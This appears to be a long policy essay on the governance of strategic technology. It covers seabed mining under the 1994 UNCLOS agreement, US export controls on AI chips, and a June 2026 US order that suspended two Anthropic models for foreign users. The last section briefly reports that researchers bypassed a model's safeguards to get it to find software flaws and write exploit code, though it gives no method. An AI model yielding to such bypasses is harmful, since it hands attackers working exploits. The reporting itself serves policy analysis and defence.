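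The remaining technology duty is weak. The Authority "may request" that miners and their governments help the Enterprise or a developing country to obtain technology, on commercial terms and with protection for intellectual property. Governments promise to cooperate and to ensure that their companies do. Stoll (1995) examined how much obligation this leaves. On the plain wording of these provisions, a government that did nothing would break its promise, but a company could probably offer its technology at a high price without causing a breach.

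The last row of the table matters most to investors. The new chambers are groups of Council members that vote separately: four large consumers or importers of the metals, four large investors, four large exporters, and the developing countries elected to the other seats. Three of the four investors can now block a decision that the other 33 members support. The developing countries also gained a veto, but they needed it less because they already had enough votes to block most decisions.

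The 1994 rules made it easier for the Council to reject an application that the Authority's expert commission has recommended, which was worse for miners. Under the 1982 text, rejection required consensus, so one member other than the sponsor could save the application. Rejection now requires a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber, so two of the four investors can save it. The larger gain for miners was the end of the output cap, which could have kept a company with an approved site from opening its mine.

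The agreement also reserves a Council seat for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention entered into force. That state is the United States, and the seat would remain reserved for it even if China's economy became larger. Because mining regulations and revenue sharing still require consensus, an American delegate could veto both. Designers of international AI agencies face a similar choice between giving each country one vote and giving extra power to the countries that build the technology.

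Brown (1995), in *The 1994 Agreement on the Implementation of Part XI*, judged that the changes had removed the obstacle to membership for the main industrial powers. Most of them did join: Germany in 1994, France, Japan and China in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997. The Convention now has 172 parties, according to *FN:s havsrättskonvention (UNCLOS)* on the Swedish legal database lagen.nu. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never voted on whether to join the Convention.

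### American permits since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law for seabed mining, including in international waters. He wanted metal supplies that did not depend on China. He also ordered a study of whether benefits could feasibly be shared internationally outside the existing system.

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days through its American subsidiary. Another subsidiary, sponsored by the Pacific island state of Nauru, already held an exploration contract for a site reserved for developing countries. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause of the 1994 agreement that gave the Council two years to finish its mining regulations. The Council missed the deadline, and the company sought approval from the United States instead.

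American officials argue that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, and that a treaty the United States never joined cannot remove it. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, answers that no state may exploit the area unilaterally, and many member governments regard this rule as binding on non-members too. James (2026) objects in *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* that the American route bypasses UN protections against risks in international waters.

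In June 2026 a second company, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., announced that its exploration application had passed an early regulatory check (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). NOAA, the US ocean agency, certified The Metals Company's exploration application later in the year. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September because the agency had not published the supporting documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The Metals Company expects a decision on both its exploration licence and its mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The areas claimed under American law are now similar in size to those licensed by the Authority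 (The Maritime Executive, *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*).

The Authority still has no mining regulations. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the Council postponed them again at its meeting of 13 to 24 July 2026 and extended a disputed exploration contract. Some member governments want to pause mining to protect life on the ocean floor, and because the regulations need consensus, a few members can delay them.

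### Did the compromise save the system or empty it?

The 1994 agreement arguably saved the system by bringing industrial countries into it. Without it, Britain, Germany and Japan might have gone on licensing their own companies, as the United States does now. Instead their companies and agencies applied to the Authority, as did those of China and Russia, and the Authority has issued about thirty exploration contracts. For three decades nobody mined the deep seabed commercially outside its rules. Developing countries also kept the ban on national ownership, the reserved sites and the principle that revenue should be shared.

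Critics can answer that the developing countries kept the principles but lost the means of acting on them. The Enterprise has never mined anything. Nauru sponsored a foreign company to use a reserved site, and this brought it fees and the prospect of payments but no mining industry of its own. The United States, whose objections did most to shape the 1994 text, still stayed out of the treaty and acted outside it when it wanted the metals.

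The first reading is stronger, mainly because the 1982 duty to transfer technology would probably have delivered nothing. It applied only to companies that chose to sign a contract, and several of the countries with the best technology had refused to take part. There was also no profitable mining system to transfer, since Mero's forecasts of easy wealth had been badly wrong. In the compromise, developing countries gave up a right of little practical value, and nearly every industrial state joined. Their mistake was to make all the concessions before the United States had ratified. If the new terms had depended on US ratification, developing countries would have kept something to bargain with, though Germany, Japan and the others might have stayed out longer.

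The Authority still has some influence over the American permits, because its members are forbidden to recognise rights to minerals taken outside its rules. The Metals Company has planned to use a Swiss-based ship operator and a Japanese smelter, and both countries are parties to the Convention. If they enforce that rule, an American permit will be worth less than it appears.

Developing countries that ask for a share in AI today have less to offer than they did in the 1970s. Seabed miners wanted secure title to sites that belonged to no country, and an international body could grant it. AI companies build their data centres on national territory, under governments that already protect their property, so they do not need a UN licence to operate. A duty to sell AI would also have to require a continuing supply of new models, because a buyer with only one frontier model would soon fall behind.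 Mining machinery, by contrast, stays useful for years, and the 1982 rules gave the Enterprise at least a decade to ask for it.

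## US export controls on AI chips

Starting in October 2022, the United States alone wrote the rules that determine who may buy the most advanced AI chips. The rules can apply even to a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a customer in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers them and can change a country's access by publishing a notice, whereas governments negotiated for 27 years before agreeing on lasting terms for the seabed.

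### How American law reaches foreign factories

Nvidia, TSMC and ASML each dominate one step in making AI chips, and other steps are nearly as concentrated. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make almost all high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. American companies supply most of the software for laying out chips and many of the machines in every advanced chip factory.

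The United States can apply its export law to foreign chipmakers because they use American tools. Under the foreign direct product rule, that law covers a chip made abroad if its maker relied directly on certain American technology or software, or made it in a plant whose major equipment is a product of such technology. In practice, this covers every leading AI chip. If TSMC ignored the rule, it would risk losing its American machines and customers. BIS used an expanded version against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips that September.

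The United States still needs its allies' help to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. ASML's most advanced machines require a Dutch export licence. The Dutch government granted one for a Chinese customer in 2018 but let it lapse after American pressure, and ASML never shipped the machine. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their controls on other chipmaking equipment in 2023, again at American urging.

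### The first controls on China

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. The first broad controls on AI chips followed on 7 October. They required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both its calculating speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Both speeds matter in training, when thousands of chips work on one model.

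Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS stopped using data-exchange speed as a criterion, so those chips needed licences too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was much slower at calculating but had fast memory, which suited it to running trained models. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and additional types of chipmaking equipment to "impair the capability to produce" advanced chips in countries of concern.

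### Rationing by country

Under these controls, Chinese companies could still get chips through third countries. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) said the rule might be the most ambitious use of technology in statecraft in modern history.

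AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could import chips almost freely for use in those countries. BIS would normally refuse licences for China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. Each of the remaining countries, about 150 in all, got a fixed allowance.

BIS set the allowances in total processing performance (TPP), which for one chip is

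TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers it works on

An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Switzerland was in the middle tier and could import chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 49,900 H100s (790,000,000 ÷ 15,832). Chips it already owned did not count toward this limit, and neither did weaker ones such as the H20, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out.

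Swiss buyers also had ways around the allowance.

| Route into Switzerland | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| National allowance, 2025–27 | 790 million TPP | 50,000 |
| The same, if the Swiss government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP | 100,000 |
| A company that BIS approved to build in Switzerland | 5.06 billion TPP by 2027 | 320,000 |
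| An approved cloud company from the United States or a partner country | 7 percent of the company's AI computing power | Depends on the company |

According to Steptoe's *The diffusion rule is retired but AI remains in geopolitical crosshairs*, neither small orders nor chips for approved companies counted against the national allowance, but approval came with many conditions. A company had to have guards or an intrusion alarm in place around the clock, pay for yearly security audits and show that it no longer depended on advanced Chinese chips. If a company was approved for a single country, that country's government also had to reach an arrangement with Washington, which either side could cancel.

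The terms in the last row of the table favoured American cloud companies. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Switzerland, more than the whole national allowance. It would have had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States and could have put no more than a quarter outside the United States and its 18 partners. The rule didn't restrict using models through a company's service or renting chips to run them. A middle-tier country could therefore have as much first-level access as it could pay for, while the United States rationed the third level, owning chips, and made the fourth, building frontier models, very hard to reach.

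A fixed allowance would also have become less useful as AI clusters grew. In March 2025, Switzerland's allowance of 50,000 H100s was equal to a quarter of the chips in the largest known AI cluster. By late November 2026, the largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, held the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. That is about thirty times Switzerland's allowance.

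### Objections from the middle tier

The tiers divided members of existing alliances. The 18 partners included ten members of the European Union but not the other 17, so a company in Munich could have imported chips freely while one in Warsaw would have competed for a share of the allowance for Poland, also a NATO member. *Computational Resource Control*, from MP-IDSA in India, which was also in the middle tier, observed that the rule placed Singapore, a trusted US partner, in the same tier as Yemen.

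Other critics objected to the dependence the rule would create. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* described an artificial shortage in about 150 countries, with a few American companies distributing the chips. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described a two-tiered world order and argued that the rule was very unlikely to work and might even backfire. If Washington could decide the size of another country's AI industry, that country's government would have strong reasons to look for another supplier.

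Most of the 150 countries would not have come close to 50,000 advanced chips by 2027. The limit mattered to the few with money and plans for large data centres, such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, India and Switzerland. For them, uncertainty about later years may have been worse than the limit itself. The permission covered three years, and BIS was to review allowances for later years annually, which would have made it very difficult to finance a data centre meant to run for fifteen years.

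Chinese companies were already getting chips through other countries, so the rule's supporters had a real problem to solve. A national allowance limits how many chips can be diverted through a country, but it does little to prevent this, and it restricts honest buyers as much as smugglers.

### Repeal, export packages and Pax Silica

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS also promised a replacement. Officials said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The allowances therefore never limited anyone, and there is no evidence of how they would have worked.

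The new administration also wanted to keep a lead over China and tie other countries to American technology, but it expected to tie them by selling them more of it. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies assemble complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign customers, and the government supports chosen packages with diplomacy and finance. A country that buys a whole package gets working AI sooner than if it bought the parts separately. It also becomes more dependent on American technology, because replacing the chips may mean replacing the software that runs on them.

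The State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative on the AI supply chain, in December 2025. Its members signed a non-binding declaration to cooperate on the materials, energy, factories and computing that AI requires, and to reduce their dependence on suppliers they do not trust. The early signatories included Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies ASML and TSMC are among the most important in the chain, took part in the first meeting but did not sign there.

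Five of these signatories (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) had been in the middle tier of the diffusion rule. The United States now treated them as partners because they had minerals, money, engineers or ports that it wanted. But signing did not guarantee access to chips. In November 2026 BIS imposed a new licence requirement on Singapore, citing the risk that chips would go on to China.

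### Sales to China

BIS stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, and the administration reversed that decision in the summer. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The seller has to show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before export. Shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States.

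That limit was generous, since CNAS (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, about 85 percent of them in the United States, which would allow China to buy up to 850,000. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so this was about 17 times what the diffusion rule had offered Switzerland over three years. China might still receive fewer, because BIS could refuse any application and Chinese officials could discourage purchases, as they had done with the H20.

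Supporters of these sales argue that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them, and that Huawei will lose customers it needs to improve. Opponents reply that the chips help China train better models now, while any delay to Huawei is uncertain. Chinese buyers can also use the H200s while still supporting Huawei, so the sales might speed up China's AI without doing much to slow its chip industry.

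### The rule on remote use

Chinese companies could use American chips without owning them. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese developer could therefore legally train a model in Malaysia on Nvidia chips that it could not have shipped to Shanghai.

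A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely closes this route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. Data centres that an operator runs as one system count together towards this threshold. Operators that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future chip supplies.

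The rule also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. The same notice formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, but the exemption revives one of that rule's main features by letting middle-tier countries host large amounts of compute under American ownership. BIS (2026) justified the new rule by arguing that restricting chip shipments achieves little if customers can use the same chips remotely, and said it still wanted the world to adopt American technology for legitimate business.

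The Chinese government regards the controls as an attempt to hold back a competitor under the pretext of national security. In December 2022 it brought a case at the World Trade Organization, and the United States answered that the organisation had no authority to judge security measures. In October 2025 China copied the American method by announcing licence requirements for some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals essential to many electronic products. It suspended the requirements the next month during a trade truce.

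China's complaint has some merit because the controls cover hospitals and universities as well as weapons laboratories. The United States replies that nobody can reliably separate civilian from military uses once the chips have arrived. Even if both points are right, the controls give China a motive to act early, as the theory of preventive war describes. China has so far responded with trade measures and investment in its own chips.

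### Effects on training

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images and worked out how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips filled the buildings.

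They calculated that Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Epoch AI's later figure for Colossus 2 raises the ratio to about 18, and even the top of the range for Horinger would be less than a tenth of Colossus 2's computing power. Two other Chinese data centres may be slightly larger than Horinger, but Colossus 2 would still be far larger than either.

The controls caused only part of this gap. American companies have far more private money to spend on data centres, and Huawei would probably trail Nvidia even without them. But a Chinese company with the money and electricity for a larger data centre cannot simply fill it with Nvidia's best chips, as its American competitors do.

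China made up for much of the shortage by renting computing power abroad. In October 2026 the Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, put the foreign computing power available to China through the cloud at about one million H100-equivalents that year. This is twelve times the estimate for Horinger. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million, but it predates the rule on remote use.

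By the end of 2025, smuggling had added about eight more Horingers, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Smugglers typically buy through companies in third countries and lie about the final customer. In one case US prosecutors announced in December 2025, a network exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, and workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In 2024, analysts found processors made by TSMC inside Huawei's AI chips, although TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier.

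These routes, along with better methods and distillation, help explain how the best Chinese model could nearly match the best American one in March 2026, more than three years after the first controls. The narrow gap does not prove that compute is unimportant, because Chinese developers had much more of it than the chips legally sold to them provided.

The rule on remote use is therefore a harder test of whether the controls can slow training. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all overseas computing access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. The forecast assumes a complete cut-off, but BIS can still grant licences. Even if the interval doubled, progress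 might not halve, since each release could be a larger step.

It will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown is due to the chip controls. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American laboratories began restricting Chinese access to their models at about the same time. The technology commentator Michael Parekh wrote in November that Washington and the laboratories had acted that month against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. A developer that loses both chips and model outputs could fall behind even if either restriction alone would have had little effect.

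### Effects on use

Weaker chips can run a finished model more easily than they can train one. Different groups of chips can handle different users' requests, so a company can make up for slow chips by installing more of them and paying for more electricity, which China has in abundance. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, has adapted models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips.

The controls still make wide use of AI more expensive, and that use competes with training for the same scarce chips. A company that needs 20,000 chips to serve its customers can't use them to train its next model at the same time. Cheaper models that need less computing per request ease the shortage somewhat, but they also attract more users.

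Chip controls do least to prevent important uses of AI that need few chips. A military planning staff or a team of hackers needs far fewer chips than a chatbot with a hundred million users, and could get them from Huawei, old stocks or a smuggler. On the view that national power depends on how widely a country absorbs a technology, the controls matter if they make AI scarce throughout the Chinese economy. They are much less likely to keep the Chinese armed forces from using a model that already exists.

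### Effects on Chinese chipmaking

China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before the US imposed the controls in 2022, but the controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Huawei can use the revenue to develop new chips, and Chinese programmers now have a reason to make their software work on Huawei's chips.

US export controls on chipmaking equipment prevent SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, from buying the machines that print the densest circuits. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's six million. Huawei's new flagship chip also has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so its total output of computing power is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until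 2030, and Chinese versions of the most advanced printing machines to arrive only after that.

Huawei plans to compensate by connecting thousands of chips into one system and, from 2030, by stacking layers of circuits. Nvidia is likely to start stacking about two years earlier. If all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 were its newest model, which has half the power of an H100, they would equal about 750,000 H100s. That is less than the estimated computing power China could rent from foreign clouds that year, so domestic production could not quickly replace it if BIS refused most licences.

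American opponents of strict controls have warned that customers who cannot buy from Nvidia will turn to Huawei. That has not happened on a large scale, because Huawei has too few chips to sell. In September 2026 it shelved its plan to sell AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A middle power denied chips by the United States may resent the refusal, but for now it cannot buy comparable chips in large numbers elsewhere.

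## June 2026: the United States withdraws two AI models from foreign users

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls through BIS, ordered the American AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut both models down for everybody. The order lasted 18 days. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

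### From limited release to shutdown

These models are unusually good at finding software flaws, which defenders can repair and attackers can exploit. In early April, Anthropic gave a first version, Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. By June, they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June, the company announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

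A week later Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5, for a small number of Glasswing partners, was the same model with fewer safeguards.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The law firm Spencer Fane reports in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

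| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations |

Some early partners, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview throughout, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

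The partial return on 26 June followed a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. A French engineer at an American company on the list could therefore use Mythos 5, but a French government agency could not. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

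### The legal instrument

The department used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a single company that it needs a licence for a certain export. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is BIS's power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground clearly explains why a user in Norway should need a licence.

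The department also had to treat using a model as an export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user only sends text and receives an answer, without ever seeing the model's weights or code. The order departed from the BIS advice that had let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. A bill in Congress would have given BIS power over remote access.

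The government's best reply may be that users can copy some of a model's ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. An expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as this kind of export. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority.

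A rule about nationality stopped the service for everyone because Anthropic often does not know who is using its models. Suppose a software firm in Ohio sells hospitals a program that sends each question to Fable. Anthropic sees a request from the Ohio firm, but the person typing may be a Canadian nurse on a work visa. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not exclude her. Anthropic would have had to check the citizenship or residence status of every user, including people using its customers' products, within 90 minutes. Lutnick's second letter avoided this problem by listing organisations. That is practical for a hundred customers, but not for a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

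Reddie adds that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose, presumably because it gave American customers a reason to complain.

### The dispute over the risk

The government feared that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use the hacking abilities it shared with Mythos. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that the order contained no details of the concern. Kessler later told Congress that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks and declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

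Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same flaws. Every model the company tested could also write the exploit. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It argued that recalling models over such a minor bypass would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

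The comparison with other models is good evidence that this bypass did little harm, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. It is weaker evidence that the next bypass would also do little harm. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal bypass, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour, and a government that waited for one might act too late.

That concern is a better reason to restrict dangerous uses than to restrict users by nationality. A commentary published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the order did nothing to stop American cybercriminals but denied access to French and British defenders of critical infrastructure.

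Anthropic and the government settled the dispute with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work with government testers, and a large allocation of compute. The clearest concessions came from the American supplier, even though the order targeted foreign users.

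### What allied governments lost

In the spring, euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank had demanded access to Mythos. The model had found flaws in systems that European banks relied on, but no European institution could see the findings, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the European Commission at the end of May that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Glasswing. Agence Europe reported that the two sides were still discussing how to make the access secure. The order came within two weeks of the offer, and ENISA learned that it would not get the model.

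Britain had been closer to the programme. Its government's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos and published results in April, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). When the prime minister's office asked for a British exemption, the White House answered that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The rule against all foreigners applied to Britain despite its close cooperation, as the McMahon Act had in 1946.

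The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. They discussed exempting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, from the ban. The partners would have used the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks, according to *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026). President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment. He called the order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI, according to Newsday (2026).

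Macron made the familiar commercial argument that a supplier loses leverage by using it. But the leaders left Evian without agreeing on a scheme, and he said only that he expected progress in the coming weeks. Such a scheme would also have excluded most countries. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warned that talk of one would increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between countries with access and those without.

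### The middle powers' options

Four months before the order, Winter-Levy and Leicht warned in *The AI Divide* (2026) that middle powers' access to frontier AI depended on decisions in Washington and Beijing. They described three strategies: allying closely with one great power, playing the two against each other, and building frontier models at home. They advised countries to keep access to imported frontier models whichever strategy they chose. They expected a cut-off to do limited damage for the time being, because few hospitals, power grids or armed forces depended on frontier AI.

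Events in June were consistent with this forecast but hardly tested it, because Fable had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models remained available. Losing access to every American model after years of use would be far more harmful.

**Bargaining for guarantees** is the cheapest option. Chatham House recommends written agreements that guarantee access and specify when a supplier may suspend it. The United States would probably insist on an exception for national security, which was its reason for the June order. A promise of 90 days' notice before an existing service ends might be easier to obtain, and would give users such as hospitals time to change suppliers. Either promise is more credible from a government that would lose something by breaking it. Winter-Levy and Leicht therefore urge middle powers to protect assets that the great powers cannot easily replace, such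 as ASML's machines, though few countries have such assets.

**Hosting foreign models at home** costs much more. Projects in the European Union, South Korea and Britain provide for data centres that could host them. Hosting would probably not have kept Fable running in June, because the order also required a licence for transfers within a foreign country. An operator in Frankfurt that obeyed American law would have had to stop foreigners using the model too. Winter-Levy and Leicht add that a hosted model soon falls behind without updates.

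The Commission had proposed a large programme of this sort on 3 June. It aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, as part of an estimated €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment in chips, cloud computing and AI over a decade. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Commission had not confirmed how it would finance the programme. Only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

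**Building frontier models** is the most expensive option, and a country would still need foreign chips. France's Mistral, the strongest European developer, was in talks in June to raise $3.5 billion. Anton Leicht, who co-wrote *The AI Divide*, has since estimated in an interview with Reed that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years. That is about 140 times what Mistral was seeking, but at $125 billion a year it is less than half of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. A large coalition could therefore afford it if its members stayed together under American pressure.

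Leicht's emphasis has changed. In February he and Dean Ball argued in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that middle powers could compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In an essay after the order, he argued for the $500 billion project and dismissed anything smaller as self-deception. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj calls that essay the best on the subject but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing. The worry is reasonable, since a government that cannot raise its share of the $500 billion may still gain from a smaller project.

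**Pooling resources** on a smaller scale might be such a project. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed sharing compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Brookings suggests binding agreements to buy AI from one another's companies, which would give those companies dependable revenue. Governments already buy software, so the extra cost could be modest. But they might have to accept weaker models at first, and each member would be tempted to leave if Washington offered it something better.

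A weaker model matters more for some tasks than for others. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller, more efficient models, and questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points was worth a race. That gap probably doesn't justify a race if the task is drafting referral letters, but even a small gap could matter in cybersecurity.

**Using Chinese models** costs little and reduces dependence on the United States. A copy that a ministry had downloaded would have kept working in June. Winter-Levy and Leicht write that AI capabilities cannot be stockpiled. That is true of a service but too strong for a model with published weights, although future versions would still depend on China. An agency that defends against Chinese hackers would have good reason to avoid Chinese software.

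Most middle powers could afford to use an American service, keep a downloaded model in reserve, and employ staff who can switch between them. This would protect them against a few weeks without access. In a cut-off lasting years, they would fall steadily further behind, and only a project on the scale of Leicht's offers much protection against that.

### What governments have done since

The United States has kept the power it used in June. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners for early access. Kessler told Congress that companies that ignore this system now know BIS has "tools at our disposal". OpenAI had already limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models in late June at the government's request. Foreign governments have no formal role in these arrangements.

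The EU joined Pax Silica in the last week of June, while the ban was still in force. But a Commission spokesman said days later that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The EU and the United States were also arranging a regular dialogue on technology that was expected to cover frontier models, chips and cybersecurity.

On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover the most capable general-purpose models. It had said in the spring that it would use this power to obtain Mythos if necessary, IAPP reported. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, five months after Anthropic announced the first version. It received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Commission has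 not said whether the new powers influenced Anthropic. The right to examine a model would not have kept Fable available to European customers in June.

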